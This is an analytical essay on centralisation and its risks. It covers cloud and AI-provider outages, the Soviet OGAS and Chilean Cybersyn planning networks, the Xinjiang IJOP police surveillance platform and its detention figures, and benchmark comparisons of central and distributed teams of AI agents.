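On 5 December, a hurried change to protect customers from a newly found software vulnerability disrupted 28% of the applications behind Cloudflare's network for about 25 minutes. Cloudflare concluded that both outages came from its ability to change settings worldwide within seconds. It had long released new software in stages, and it planned to start doing the same for settings. It also planned to let traffic through if the bot detector failed. These measures mean slower or weaker protection in some emergencies, although the company judged that it rarely needed near-instant changes.

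### Microsoft, November 2026

Staged release did not prevent what was probably the largest such failure of 2026. On 12 November, Outlook and other Microsoft 365 services failed for 23 hours and 50 minutes, and people in more than 70 countries reported problems, according to IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026). Microsoft had introduced the underlying defect in July, rolled it out over several weeks and run it worldwide for more than three months without trouble.

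The defect was in the gateway, the group of servers through which traffic reaches many of these services. Charles Lamanna, a Microsoft executive, described the sequence in a statement reported in Business Standard's *Over 80% of servers were down at peak of global outage*. Nearly 14% of the gateway's capacity was already out of service. About 15 hours before the outage, the Teams chat service moved its traffic there from another gateway in a normal operation. At the US peak, servers began to hit the defect and stop responding. Automatic systems sent their traffic to healthy servers, which then failed under the extra load. Barriers meant to contain the problem failed.

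At the worst point of Microsoft's outage, more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive. Lamanna seemed to mean the whole fleet, but El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026) applies the figure to North America only. Undoing recent updates did not fix the defect, which dated from July, and waiting traffic overwhelmed servers as soon as they came back online.

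Microsoft had two different gateway systems so that one could take over from the other. Moving Teams between them meant that problems in one affected the other, at least that day. The company now plans smaller failure zones and divided gateway capacity, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026).

### AI services as shared suppliers

AI services depend on these same clouds, gateways and sign-in systems, and they add another layer of centralisation. Three companies handle most business use of language models, as Chin and colleagues noted, so thousands of firms with separate offices, staff and software may send their requests to the same few providers.

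One fault can affect many AI services at once. On 23 November 2026, errors affected five named Claude models and others, along with Anthropic's apps and the interface that businesses use. IsAIDownNow's *Claude problems on 23 November 2026* (2026) recorded problems for 78 minutes, though only for some users. A firm whose emergency plan was to switch from one Claude model to another might have gained little by doing so. The fault can also lie outside the AI company. During the Microsoft outage, tools that connected OpenAI's and Anthropic's services to Microsoft 365 returned errors, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors*.

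A second provider helps only if it shares no cloud or other critical supplier with the first and has room for the extra traffic. Customers who all switch at once could overload it, much as rerouted traffic overloaded Microsoft's servers. A flaw in a model's judgement could give every firm using the model the same wrong answer, and it would be harder to notice than an outage because the service would appear to work normally. A government can also withdraw a model from all its users at once, as happened to two models in 2026.

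Simultaneous failures do not prove a common cause. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had outages on 3 September 2026 while Microsoft's Azure cloud was having problems, but dpa-AFX's *ChatGPT, Claude And Grok Hit Outages At The Same Time* (2026) offers only speculation that Azure was responsible. US officials saw no evidence linking the failures that November at Microsoft, Apple, banks and airlines, according to Outlook India's *Apple, Microsoft, Cloudflare*.

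Disruptions seem to have become more frequent. The network-testing company Ookla counted days on which user reports about an AI service exceeded ten times their normal level. Broadband Breakfast's *Ookla* (2026) gives six such days across the leading services in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51, so the rise may reflect one provider more than the industry. User reports also do not measure how long a service was down or how much work stopped.

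### Are large providers more reliable anyway?

Defenders of large providers can argue that most customers would do worse if they ran their own systems. Few small firms could fight off a major attack or have specialists working on a database failure at midnight. Cloudflare's November 2025 outage was its first since 2019 to stop most of its core traffic, which is a good record for a service under constant attack.

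This argument concerns the average, but correlated failures can make the worst case worse even as the average improves. Suppose 100 hospitals run their own email, and each system is down for 20 hours a year at unrelated times. If they all move to one provider that is down for 10 hours a year, each hospital's downtime halves. But all 100 now lose email together for those 10 hours, which would almost never have happened before.

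The available counts do not show how large the average advantage is. Financial Express' *Microsoft, AWS, Google Cloud* (2026) cites a tracker that recorded 18 major outages at AWS, Azure, Google Cloud and Cloudflare between January and 10 November 2026, and 62 since the start of 2020. That leaves 44 for the previous six years, or about seven a year. The providers grew over that period, and the tracker does not show how often their customers' own systems would have failed.

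For a shop that competes with its neighbours, average reliability probably matters most, and a large provider may well be the better choice. Hospitals also rely on one another to take patients when their systems fail. During the Microsoft outage, hundreds of British hospitals, clinics and community services had trouble at the same time, and some cancelled operations or went back to paper records.

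## Planning an economy by computer in the Soviet Union and Chile

While ARPANET was growing, two socialist governments tried to use computer networks to manage their economies. The Soviet Union never built the enormous network it planned, but Chile built a small one within months, in a project called Cybersyn. Its most important use was one the designers had not planned.

Soviet factories made what the state plan specified, so planners had to match each factory's output to what other factories needed. *The Soviet web* (Reynolds, 2017) describes how a miscalculated target could cause shortages up and down the chain of command and from one year to the next. By 1960, about 3 million officials were trying to track the economy. According to one forecast, within 20 years meeting the growth targets would require as many officials as the country had workers. Factory managers coped through favours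 and private deals outside the plan. Computers seemed to offer planners the extra capacity that a controller needs under Ashby's law.

### Glushkov's national network

Anatoly Kitov, who ran a computer centre for the defence ministry, proposed in 1959 that the armed forces and the civilian economy share one network of military computer centres. He also criticised the ministry for neglecting computers, and he lost his job and his party membership.

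Viktor Glushkov, the mathematician who directed the Institute of Cybernetics in Kyiv, took up the idea. In *Memoires of Victor Glushkov*, recollections he dictated in hospital shortly before his death, he says he designed a national network between 1962 and 1964 at the personal request of Alexei Kosygin, who became premier in 1964. He sent the design to the government, which made no decision. The project became known as OGAS, the Russian initials for All-State Automated System.

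OGAS would have had three levels. Up to 20,000 computers in factories and other workplaces would have sent data to several hundred regional centres, which would have passed it to one centre in Moscow. Reynolds reports that the plan required 300,000 operators, 30 years of work and 20 billion rubles. Glushkov expected the first 15 years of investment to pay for itself five times over, according to P2P Foundation's *OGAS*.

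Under Glushkov's design, authorised workers and managers anywhere in the country would be able to enter information into a central database and consult it. Glushkov also hoped that electronic receipts would eventually replace money. But CIRSD's *The Soviet InterNyet* explains that state plans, not market prices, would still have determined what the economy produced. The computers would help planners predict more quickly where supply and demand would balance.

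Glushkov ran his own institute differently. He gave each deputy an area and refused to overrule them, even when he thought they were wrong, because he believed a director should not cancel in five minutes what a subordinate had spent hours deciding. He admitted that this worked with two levels of management but much less well with three or more, because his deputies tried to handle everything themselves. A national planning system would have had many more levels.

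### How rival ministries defeated OGAS

On 1 October 1970, Glushkov presented OGAS to the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, in Stalin's former Kremlin office. He was counting on Kosygin and on Leonid Brezhnev, the party leader, but both were absent. The finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov, saw the project as a threat to his ministry and proposed instead that factories have computers without a national network linking them. The Politburo "neither fully rejected nor approved" OGAS, according to the main history of the project, quoted in Danny Reviews' *How Not to Network a Nation*. The party congress of 1971 endorsed only more local systems.

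In *How Not to Network a Nation* (2016), the media scholar Benjamin Peters argues that competition between self-interested institutions defeated the Soviet networks, while ARPANET benefited from state subsidies and cooperation between researchers, a reversal of how socialists and capitalists were expected to behave. The Soviet state looked like a strict hierarchy, but its ministries competed for money and influence with few rules to restrain them. OGAS needed the ministries' help, but it would have exposed the waste that some of them depended on.

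*The Cybernetics Scare and the Origins of the Internet* (2009), an essay by the historian Slava Gerovitch in *Baltic Worlds*, describes how economists asked the defence ministry in the mid-1960s to open its own network to civilian use. The ministry replied that it got all the money it asked for, that the economists got none, and that "If we cooperate, neither of us will get any money." Glushkov's recollections include a similar case from about 1970, when he obtained orders requiring 600 factory management systems in nine ministries to follow one standard design. Only one ministry really complied, and it had started late and had little of its own to give up. Others put the standard's name on the systems they already had.

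Technology's share of the blame is less clear. In *The Soviet Internet*, a conference abstract, Peters discounts technological backwardness because the Soviet military had working networks. But those networks got money and machines first. Gerovitch reports that Lithuania had nine computers in 1968. The Moscow institute planning the economic network received its first computer in 1967, a slow one that it had to install in a local high school. Its first network joined only two machines. The military networks show that Soviet engineers could connect computers, but not that the country could have supplied and maintained 20,000 of them. Ministerial rivalry explains why the Politburo refused to start OGAS, but even with full support the project might have failed later.

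American officials saw little of this weakness. The CIA counted 350 Soviet computer centres that might become nodes of a national network, though few had more than one machine and none was linked to a network. In October 1962, an aide to President Kennedy warned that the United States would be "finished" if it kept neglecting cybernetics. A panel of scientists then examined the evidence. One member, Herbert Simon, later recalled that the panel had called the CIA's report a fairy story.

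Ministries and factories acquired many more computers in the following years, but mostly for their own use. In August 1987, the CIA (1987) still found that relatively few factory computers were connected directly to ministry or regional networks. The Soviet planners had lacked the authority to impose a central system on the ministries beneath them.

### Cybersyn's telex machines, software and control room

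Chile started with much less equipment. Salvador Allende, a socialist, became president in November 1970 and began nationalising industry. Within about a year, the state development agency, CORFO, had to manage dozens of large firms that had little in common. Fernando Flores, a young engineer there, had read the work of the British management theorist Stafford Beer and wrote to him in July 1971, and Beer arrived that November. Eden Medina, a historian of technology, based her account in *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (2011) on documents and interviews with people who worked on the project.

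The team could use only one mainframe computer, so it used telex machines rather than putting a computer in every factory. These machines sent typed messages over a public network. Each firm was to send a few figures to Santiago every day, such as output, stocks of raw materials and the number of absent workers, and staff there would enter them into the mainframe. Any telex machine could contact any other, but all the production figures went to one place.

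A program called Cyberstride then looked for unusual figures. A factory's output varies from day to day for unimportant reasons, so reporting every dip would have given managers too many alerts. Cyberstride used a statistical method that two British forecasters, Jeff Harrison and Colin Stevens, had just published. With each new figure, it estimated the probabilities of four explanations: that nothing had changed, that the figure was a one-off, that the level had jumped to a new value, or that a steady rise or fall had begun. The last two called for attention. The method could detect a decline before it became serious, which an alert triggered at a fixed limit often can't do.

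Beer also wanted one scale for comparing very different factories. For each measure, he used three values: what the plant was achieving now (its actuality), what it could achieve now with its existing resources (its capability), and what it could achieve if someone removed its bottlenecks (its potentiality). They give three ratios:

productivity = actuality ÷ capability

latency = capability ÷ potentiality

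performance = actuality ÷ potentiality = productivity × latency

A plant that uses outdated machinery well can have high productivity but poor performance. The ratios depend on estimates of capability and potentiality, so whoever made those estimates influenced how good a plant appeared.

The best-known part of Cybersyn is its operations room, which the German designer Gui Bonsiepe and his team built in Santiago. The hexagonal room had seven swivel chairs with buttons in the armrests, so people could call up charts on the wall without typing. There was no table and no paper. Red lights flashed beside problems that had reached the room. The charts were slides that designers had drawn by hand, and updating them took time. The room was a prototype, ready around the end of 1972, and nobody ever ran the economy from it. Another part of the project, an economic simulator called CHECO, also remained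 experimental. It used a programming language from the MIT group of Jay Forrester, who had earlier led the Whirlwind computer project.

Medina reports that by May 1973 the team had brought roughly a quarter of the nationalised firms into the system to some degree. These were mostly large firms, and together they accounted for about half of the nationalised sector's revenue.

### The viable system model

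Beer based Cybersyn on his theory of how an organisation survives in changing surroundings, which he called the viable system model. He took it from the human nervous system, in which the heart and lungs regulate themselves most of the time and the conscious brain deals with matters that they can't settle. The model has five functions:

1. Operations do the organisation's work. In an industry, these are the plants.
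2. Coordination keeps the operations from getting in one another's way, for example when two plants need the same trucks.
3. Internal control divides resources among the operations and looks after the whole from day to day.
4. Intelligence watches the outside world and plans for the future.
5. Policy settles conflicts between present and future needs and decides what the organisation is for.

The model is recursive, meaning that each operation should contain the same five functions on a smaller scale. A plant has its own policy and planning, and it belongs to a sector such as textiles, which is part of a larger branch of the state industry that CORFO managed. Beer gave the parts freedom for a practical reason as well as a political one. Following Ashby, he thought a centre could not match all the variety in a country's factories, so each level had to handle most of its own problems.

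The escalation rule put this into practice. When Cyberstride found an unusual change, it alerted the plant concerned first. The plant had a set time to recover, which depended on the kind of problem. The alert went to the next level only if the figure had not recovered by then. That level had its own time limit, and so on up to CORFO. Beer called these signals "algedonic", from the Greek words for pain and pleasure.

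A hypothetical cotton mill can weave 90 tonnes of cloth a week with its present equipment and could weave 120 with better looms. It normally weaves 72. Its productivity is 72 ÷ 90 = 0.8, its latency is 90 ÷ 120 = 0.75, and its performance is 0.6. A boiler valve then cracks, and output falls to 54 tonnes a week, which lowers productivity to 0.6 and performance to 0.45.

The first low figure might be a one-off. After two more days, Cyberstride classifies the drop as a change in level and alerts the mill's manager, who has five days to fix the problem. If the mechanics repair the valve on the third day, output recovers and nobody above the mill receives an alert. If they need a new valve and have none, the alert goes on the sixth day to the textile sector's committee, which can ask the other mills for a spare. If none has one, the alert passes after another few days to the branch of light industry,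 which can look outside textiles. If that fails too, the alert goes to CORFO, which can ask for foreign currency to import a valve. Meanwhile, the mill keeps working at the reduced rate.

The best argument for escalating the problem is that each level can do something the one below it can't. Escalating one level at a time wastes time, though, if the mill knows on the first day that only an imported valve would help. A manager could presumably telephone someone, but under the rule alone CORFO wouldn't be alerted for more than a week.

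The alerts were not always useful to the plants, either. In a 2014 *New Yorker* essay on Cybersyn, Evgeny Morozov describes a cement factory manager who noticed that coal was running short and travelled to the mine to solve the problem. Several days later, he received a notice from Cybersyn about a possible coal shortage. He already had the kind of local knowledge that Hayek thought a central planner would lack, and the warning came too late to add anything to it.

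### The October 1972 strike

The telex network had its most important test before the operations room was ready. In October 1972, truck owners who feared nationalisation stopped work, and shopkeepers, professionals and some factory owners joined them. Chile depended on trucks for food, fuel and raw materials, and the strike threatened to bring down the government.

Flores proposed managing the crisis with the telex machines. The government set up a command centre in the presidential palace and others for areas such as transport and energy. Factories and local officials reported what they were short of, which roads were open and where they had trucks, and the centres sent back instructions. According to Medina, the network carried about 2,000 messages a day. Officials could match one factory's shortage with another's surplus and send their remaining trucks where they were most needed.

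The government was using a fast communication network to make decisions centrally in an emergency, and the network also let people in different places deal with one another directly. This differed from the system Beer had designed, because the messages did not depend on Cyberstride and nobody waited for a plant's recovery time to run out before telling the palace.

Participants thought the network made a great difference. Beer later reported that a senior minister had told him the government would have fallen one night in October without these tools. Medina shows that the network was heavily used and that it won the project more support in the government. But workers also kept many factories open and organised their own deliveries, and the strike ended in early November after Allende brought military officers into his cabinet. Nobody can say how much worse the shortages would have been with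 only telephones and radio. According to one story, the network let about 200 loyal trucks keep Santiago supplied while 40,000 drivers were on strike. This mainly shows how few trucks the government had, and it leaves open how much of their work depended on telex.

### Could a dictator have used it?

News of the project reached the press in January 1973. The British newspaper *The Observer* ran the headline "Chile run by computer", and opposition magazines in Chile accused the government of secretly controlling people by machine. Some scientists on the British left also objected, arguing that a system that let the central government detect trouble in every factory would be as useful to a dictator as to an elected socialist.

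Beer replied in a lecture that February. He rejected the choice between centralisation, which people equate with oppression, and decentralisation, which they equate with freedom. He argued that neither extreme would work in a living body and that an organisation has to balance the two. Cybersyn was meant to leave each plant as much freedom as the survival of the whole allowed, and its filters kept most information from the people at the top. Beer also hoped workers would use the system themselves, because they knew more about their plants than any visiting expert.

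The reply describes the design fairly but does not answer the critics' main point. The escalation rule was a set of time limits in a program, and the raw figures were already in Santiago. If CORFO had set every limit to zero, it would have seen each plant's alerts as soon as the plant did, with no change to the telex machines or the statistics. The workers could not alter the limits, so a plant's freedom depended on the people who could.

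Medina reaches a similar conclusion about participation. Under the project's instructions, engineers were supposed to work with committees of workers when they modelled a factory, but they often dealt with managers or talked down to the workers. She found little sign that workers shaped or used the system. The room's designers avoided keyboards partly because they expected its users to be men who did not type, since typing was seen as women's work. Medina argues that Beer and his colleagues tried to build political values into a technology, but that those values depended on how the organisations around it behaved.

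A dictator, General Pinochet, took power in the coup of 11 September 1973. The military looked into Cybersyn, found no use for it and dismantled the operations room. This is only weak evidence that the design was safe, because Pinochet's government soon turned to free-market policies and sold off many state firms, so it had little need for a system to manage them.

### What each network would have centralised

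| | OGAS as planned | Cybersyn as designed | Chile during the strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Information** | One national database, open to authorised users at every level | All figures in one computer, with unsolved problems rising level by level | Urgent reports straight to the command centres |
| **Decision** | State planners, with help from computer models | The plant first, then each higher level in turn | Government officials, with some direct deals between factories |
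| **Power to stop** | The state bodies that already held it | The managers and agencies that already held it | Shared with the truck owners, who could halt deliveries |

Both projects would have put information in one place, but they differed in who was supposed to act on it. Glushkov wanted to give the planners complete information and better calculations, while Beer assumed that complete information would be useless to them and tried to withhold most of it. Beer's approach needed far less computing power, which is one reason Chile got part of it working on a single mainframe.

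Neither project gave its centre a new power to stop anything. A Chilean factory would keep running if its telex machine broke, and Cyberstride could send warnings but could not switch off machines. The government could replace a factory's manager with or without the network, because it controlled the factory. In both countries, people outside the control system held the most important power to stop things. Soviet ministries could refuse to connect their computers, and Chilean truck owners could keep their trucks off the road.

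## The police data platform in Xinjiang

Unlike Cybersyn, which collected a few figures a day about each factory, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) collected information about people. Police in Xinjiang, a region of north-western China, used it to combine records on the population and pick out individuals for investigation. CETC, the state-owned military contractor behind the platform, announced in March 2016 that it had won a contract for a program that would predict terrorism from unusual behaviour.

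Late that year, the authorities began mass detentions of Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims, a population of about 13 million. By 2019, credible estimates put the number in "political education" camps at up to a million. In August 2017, Chen Quanguo, the region's Communist Party secretary, ordered that surveillance leave "no blind spots, no gaps, no blanks unfilled". The philosopher Nick Bostrom has discussed the same aim on a global scale as a defence against catastrophic technologies. Two sources show how far the surveillance fell short of Chen's order and how much harm the platform still did.

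### The app and the leaked papers

The first source is the phone app that police and other officials used to communicate with IJOP. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) describes how the organisation obtained a copy in early 2018 and enlisted Cure53, a Berlin security company, to reverse engineer it (take it apart to work out what it does). They recreated many of the app's screens, and a person who knew the app recognised them. The app's digital certificate also matched that of another app from the same developer, a company CETC owned at the time. The researchers had no password and did not connect to the police servers, so they could see the app's instructions to officials but not how the central system made decisions.

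The second source is the China Cables, which an anonymous source gave to the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ). They include a manual for running the camps and intelligence bulletins from June 2017 about people IJOP had flagged. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Secret documents reveal how China mass detention camps work* (2019), ICIJ compared the documents with state media reports and public notices from the time, cross-checked signatures, consulted experts and confirmed the contents with people who had been in the camps. Catholic News Agency (2019) reports that linguists found the writing similar to other classified Chinese documents, and that ICIJ published the originals with its translations.

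The app and the papers agree closely. For example, when an identity card disappeared from IJOP's records, the app gave officials a list of possible reasons that included criminal detention and political education, two of the outcomes that the bulletins give figures for. But Human Rights Watch published its findings six months before the leak, so a forger could have read them. The signatures and the witnesses are stronger evidence that the papers are real.

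### What the platform collected and flagged

Machines collected much of the data. They included cameras, some with facial recognition, and devices that recorded the unique addresses of nearby phones and computers. Drivers had to swipe their identity cards to buy petrol. The platform also drew on records of electricity use and parcel deliveries. At some checkpoints, "data doors" copied identifying numbers from people's phones without their knowledge.

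Officials had to type in much of the rest. The app prompted them to record a person's height, blood type, religious and political status, car and bank account, and it linked everything to the person's national identity number. Since 2014, the authorities had sent 200,000 officials from government agencies, state firms and public institutions to visit people's homes regularly, and they trained many of them to use the app.

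Human Rights Watch found that much of the system, which CETC had advertised as a way to predict terrorism, seemed to run on simple if-then rules. If the person buying petrol was not the car's registered owner, an official had to find out why. The app listed 36 types of person for special attention. They included unofficial imams and relatives of people who had blown themselves up, but also people who seldom used their front door or had given up their smartphones. Officials also had to look for 51 internet tools, mostly foreign messaging services such as WhatsApp and programs for getting around censorship. A person could come under suspicion because a relative had opened a new phone account.

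Some of the 36 types were gaps in the government's own records. One was a household whose electricity meter number was missing from the data officials had collected on a home visit. Another was a household where officials had found a different number of people than it had reported. A clerical error could therefore look the same as an attempt to hide something.

Rules like these produced long lists. *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 9* (2017), one of the leaked papers, reports that at least 4,122 people had used the same identity card to open and close an account three or more times in less than two years. *Bulletin No. 2* (2017) lists 1,535 people from Xinjiang who had taken foreign nationality and applied for Chinese visas. A handwritten note on each bulletin told local party officials to arrange investigations quickly, although neither pattern is evidence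 of a crime.

### From a flag to a camp

IJOP sent individual alerts to officials as "investigative missions". If a household used an unusual amount of electricity, an official received the dates and meter readings, questioned the household and chose an explanation from a menu, which included innocent reasons such as new appliances, building work and farming. If there was no good explanation, the official decided whether the police should investigate further.

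When a checkpoint identified someone on a list, the police app could show officers an instruction to collect information, hold the person for questioning or make an arrest immediately. A former detainee whom Human Rights Watch calls Alim moved around freely for a week after his release. Then an alarm went off as he entered a shopping mall, and police took him to a station. An officer told him that the police updated the list every day and advised him to stay at home. The checkpoints thus let the authorities control who could enter the mall and, elsewhere, whole towns.

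The best figures on what happened to flagged people come from *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14* (2017), issued by the Autonomous Regional Party Committee Command, which was directing the crackdown. The bulletin covers four prefectures in southern Xinjiang from 19 to 25 June 2017. IJOP notified local governments of 24,412 "suspicious persons" that week.

| Outcome | People | Share of those flagged |
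|---|---|---|
| Sent to "education and training" | 15,683 | 64.2% |
| "Temporarily unable to be detained" | 5,508 | 22.6% |
| Put under preventative surveillance | 2,096 | 8.6% |
| Criminally detained | 706 | 2.9% |
| No outcome given | 419 | 1.7% |

The Irish Times' *China Cables* gives the same totals and concludes that the authorities considered almost everyone flagged worthy of detention. That is fair if we include the 5,508 people they could not yet detain, which brings the share to about 90%. They actually detained 67%. The newspaper took its figures from the same leaked document, so they do not independently confirm the totals. The prefecture figures for the two kinds of detention add up exactly to the totals, but those for people flagged add up to 200 more than the total, perhaps because of an error in the original or the translation. The data cover one week in four prefectures during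 an intense campaign, which is too little to support an estimate for the whole region or a whole year.

### Why officials acted on the flags

The same bulletin shows that the platform's data was often poor. Local officials reported that some flagged people had moved away or registered their homes elsewhere. Others had phones registered under false names or used someone else's identity card. Some had died, but other people were still using their documents, and some could not be found.

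The Autonomous Regional Party Committee Command treated these reports as a sign of danger and slack work, though an engineer might have taken them as a reason to check the data and the rules. It called people who were hard to check "risks within risks" and ordered officials to pursue cases even when the person had died or apparently did not exist. A public official cleared by the investigation could write a guarantee with his employer, and a student might receive only "criticism and education". The orders describe no similar way to clear anybody else. The Command also told officials to match the treatment to the kinds of tag a person carried, and people in a group with many tags faced harsher measures.

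The platform also monitored the officials who used it. The app logged their location when they submitted information and scored them on the tasks they completed. One official said that colleagues had worked so hard to keep up that their eyes were red. During the campaign, the authorities also detained officials they considered disloyal, and those from ethnic minorities were in particular danger. Officials could later be blamed for clearing someone, so recommending detention was much less risky for them.

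Having a person make the final decision offered little protection when that person was afraid to disagree with the platform. An official in Xinjiang could think a flag was absurd and still have good reason to act on it, so the problem was not automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.

The lack of outside inspection also meant that the platform's mistakes led to little improvement. Officials reported to the centre on every mission, but the reports mainly recorded whether they had acted, so detaining a harmless person would have counted as a completed task. Courts, newspapers or independent organisations might have pointed out the errors, which harmed the people under surveillance, but China's courts are not independent and the government is hostile to newspapers and organisations that are.

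The rules may also have been adequate for what the authorities wanted. Official campaign documents stated that people "who ought to be taken, should be taken", which Human Rights Watch reads as an aim to detain as many untrustworthy people as possible. For that aim, the rules only had to produce a list of names with a reason for each, whether or not they accurately predicted who would commit violence.

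### The Chinese government's explanation

The Chinese government says its policies in Xinjiang are a response to separatism, terrorism and extremism. There had been serious violence, including the 2014 bombing of a market in Urumqi, the regional capital. In March 2019, the government said it had arrested nearly 13,000 terrorists in the region since 2014. According to RFE/RL, a US-funded broadcaster, Beijing says the camps provide vocational training and steer Muslims away from extremism.

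When the China Cables appeared, the Chinese embassy in London called them "fabrication and fake news". According to the Los Angeles Times, it told reporters that there had been "no single terrorist incident in the past three years" and that the authorities fully respected detainees' personal freedom.

Outsiders can't easily check the claim about attacks, because the government controls information about violence in the region. Even if the claim is true, it does not show that IJOP prevented any attacks. The authorities had introduced the platform alongside street-corner police stations, checkpoints and mass detention, and detaining a large part of a population might reduce violence whether or not the platform identified the right people. Human Rights Watch also found that many, if not most, of the behaviours IJOP flagged had no clear connection with terrorism.

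### Signs of change since 2019

In 2017, CETC, the company that built IJOP, set up a laboratory in Urumqi with the police to study how data from phones and checkpoints could predict people's behaviour. If that work reached the platform, learned predictions may have replaced some of its simple rules, but no public evidence shows that they have.

Evidence from 2026 is mostly about surveillance in general. *Monitoring the Frontier* (Kondi, 2026), a report for the research organisation C4ADS, uses government and company records to trace purchases of surveillance technology in Xinjiang, Tibet, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong. *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"* (Tatlow and Feng, 2026) puts the number of procurement records at more than 300,000. Kondi found the same surveillance architecture in all four places, supplied through networks designed to stay ahead of foreign sanctions and export controls.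 Such records are good evidence of what the state bought, but weaker evidence of how officers used it.

The party's intentions seem to have changed little. A conference of security officials in Urumqi in February 2026 called for faster work on an "integrated prevention-and-control" system, according to Asianet Newsable's *ETGE urges global action on China's 'coercive' system in Xinjiang*. The account comes from an exile group that opposes Chinese rule, and the phrase may not refer to IJOP. Global Voices' *West-to-east energy, east-to-west computing* (2026) reports that officials now promote Xinjiang as a source of computing power for AI. That could allow more elaborate analysis, though the rules in the 2017 app would have needed very little computing power.

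### Six systems in six countries

Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared IJOP with five other systems to find which features help governments behave in authoritarian ways. They chose systems that used AI, operated under different kinds of government and had enough public documentation in English. They followed each system through ten stages, from idea and purchase to testing, oversight and current use, working mostly from sources they examined in July and August 2025. They then looked for features that supported any of six authoritarian practices, such as weakening oversight or punishing people before they had done anything.

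| System | Country | Use |
|---|---|---|
| IJOP | China | Policing in Xinjiang |
| Sfera | Russia | Paying by face scan on the Moscow metro, and later detaining protesters |
| Lavender | Israel | Identifying suspected militants in Gaza as military targets |
| Live facial recognition vans | United Kingdom | Finding suspects in public places |
| SlimmeCheck | Netherlands | Detecting welfare fraud in Amsterdam |
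| Flock Safety | United States | Reading vehicle number plates |

Sania and colleagues measured centralisation by how much control executive authorities had over a system and how many data sources fed it. IJOP and Sfera were the most centralised. Few institutions could veto or restrain either system, and Russia's law on biometric data exempts the police and security services from its restrictions. Sfera began as a convenient way to pay fares, but in 2022 it helped the authorities detain 141 people in connection with protests. Some former protesters said police had arrested them pre-emptively before major holidays.

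Flock Safety, a private company with cameras in more than 6,000 US cities, was the most fragmented. Its customers, which include businesses and neighbourhood associations as well as police forces, own the data their cameras collect. As a result, no one official can direct the whole system, but it is also hard to establish who is responsible for misuse. Police have to record a reason for each search, yet many give reasons too vague for an auditor to check, and the company can't detect abuse by its users. Local police and federal agencies have also shared data informally, which has got around state laws that restrict it. Sania and colleagues warn that such a network may be harder to dismantle than a central one, because nobody has the authority to switch it all off.

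This challenges the idea that dispersing control is enough to prevent abuse, but it does not show that the two arrangements are equally dangerous. The study looked for features that enable authoritarian practices and left those that restrain them for later work, so it can't weigh one against the other. Journalists and civil liberties groups exposed many of the problems with Flock Safety, but people in Xinjiang have no comparable way to challenge IJOP. Sania and colleagues count IJOP among the systems that are still expanding, but the works they cite for this claim are from 2020 and 2024, and the later one is about Shanghai.

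Only SlimmeCheck is confirmed to have formally ended. Amsterdam had tested it in a pilot with outside evaluators, who found signs of bias. It also performed worse than the city's existing method, and officials could cite both results when they abandoned it. IJOP also began with a pilot, but the Chinese authorities have not disclosed its results.

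## Experiments with central and distributed teams of AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as web search and choosing each step based on the result of the last. Teams of agents are easier to experiment on than historical systems, because researchers can give the same task to teams that differ only in structure and count how often each succeeds. Nobody can rerun Chile's 1972 strike without the telex network, or find out how Xinjiang's police would have used a platform that outsiders could inspect.

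### Five ways to connect agents

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared five structures:

- One agent does everything itself and keeps a single record of its work.
- Independent agents work in parallel without communicating, and a final step joins their answers without comparing them.
- An orchestrator gives work to other agents, checks what they send back and combines it.
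- Peers send messages directly to one another and try to agree on an answer.
- A hybrid team has an orchestrator, but its workers can also talk among themselves.

Suppose a user asks whether a retailer's profit margin rose after it bought a competitor. Before the purchase, the retailer had revenue of $400 million and costs of $360 million, a margin of 10%. Afterwards it had revenue of $500 million and costs of $460 million, so the margin fell to 8%. One agent misreads the accounts and reports the later costs as $440 million, which would make the margin 12% and reverse the answer.

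An orchestrator might ask one worker for the revenue, another for the costs and a third for news about the purchase. If the second worker gets the costs wrong but the third finds an article that puts them at $460 million, the orchestrator can spot the conflict and send the second worker back to the accounts. Without another report of the costs, the orchestrator will probably pass the mistake on unless it opens the accounts itself.

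Peers have to divide the work themselves. In the peer version of *PANDA* (2026), a design for agent teams, the agents first agree on a plan and send it to everyone, and each keeps its own copy of the task's state. The agent that looked up the revenue has read the same accounts, so it can challenge the $440 million figure directly. But the mistaken agent may persuade the others, and the team needs a way to end the argument, such as a vote or a fixed number of rounds.

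Connecting n workers to an orchestrator takes n lines of communication, while connecting n peers to each other takes n(n − 1)/2. Both designs take three lines for three workers or peers, but for ten, the orchestrator design takes 10 and the peer design takes 45.

### Which tasks gained from an orchestrator

Kim and colleagues used nine models, three each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The most capable were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the first version of the study, they ran every model in all five structures on four sets of tasks, making 180 configurations. Kim and Liu (2026) summarised this version for Google Research's blog in *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*. A later version added two more sets of tasks. Anthropic had withdrawn one model by then, so only eight models ran on the new sets, which brought the total to 260 configurations. Each orchestrator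 had three workers, and the independent and peer teams had three agents each. Every structure used the same prompts and tools.

| Task set | The agents' task | Success, one agent | Success, orchestrator and workers | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Answer a junior analyst's questions | 34.9% | 63.1% | +80.8% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Find facts spread over several websites | 31.8% | 31.9% | +0.2% |
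| Workbench | Do office work with 16 tools | 62.9% | 62.1% | −1.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix reported faults in real software | 52.2% | 50.6% | −3.1% |
| Terminal-Bench | Administer computers from a command line | 34.4% | 27.8% | −19.2% |
| PlanCraft | Craft items in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | −50.3% |

Peers did slightly worse than the orchestrated teams on finance (60.9%) but better on web search (34.7%) and office work (66.4%). Independent agents also gained on finance but fell to 17.0% on PlanCraft. Across all teams and tasks, the average change from using a team was −0.3%.

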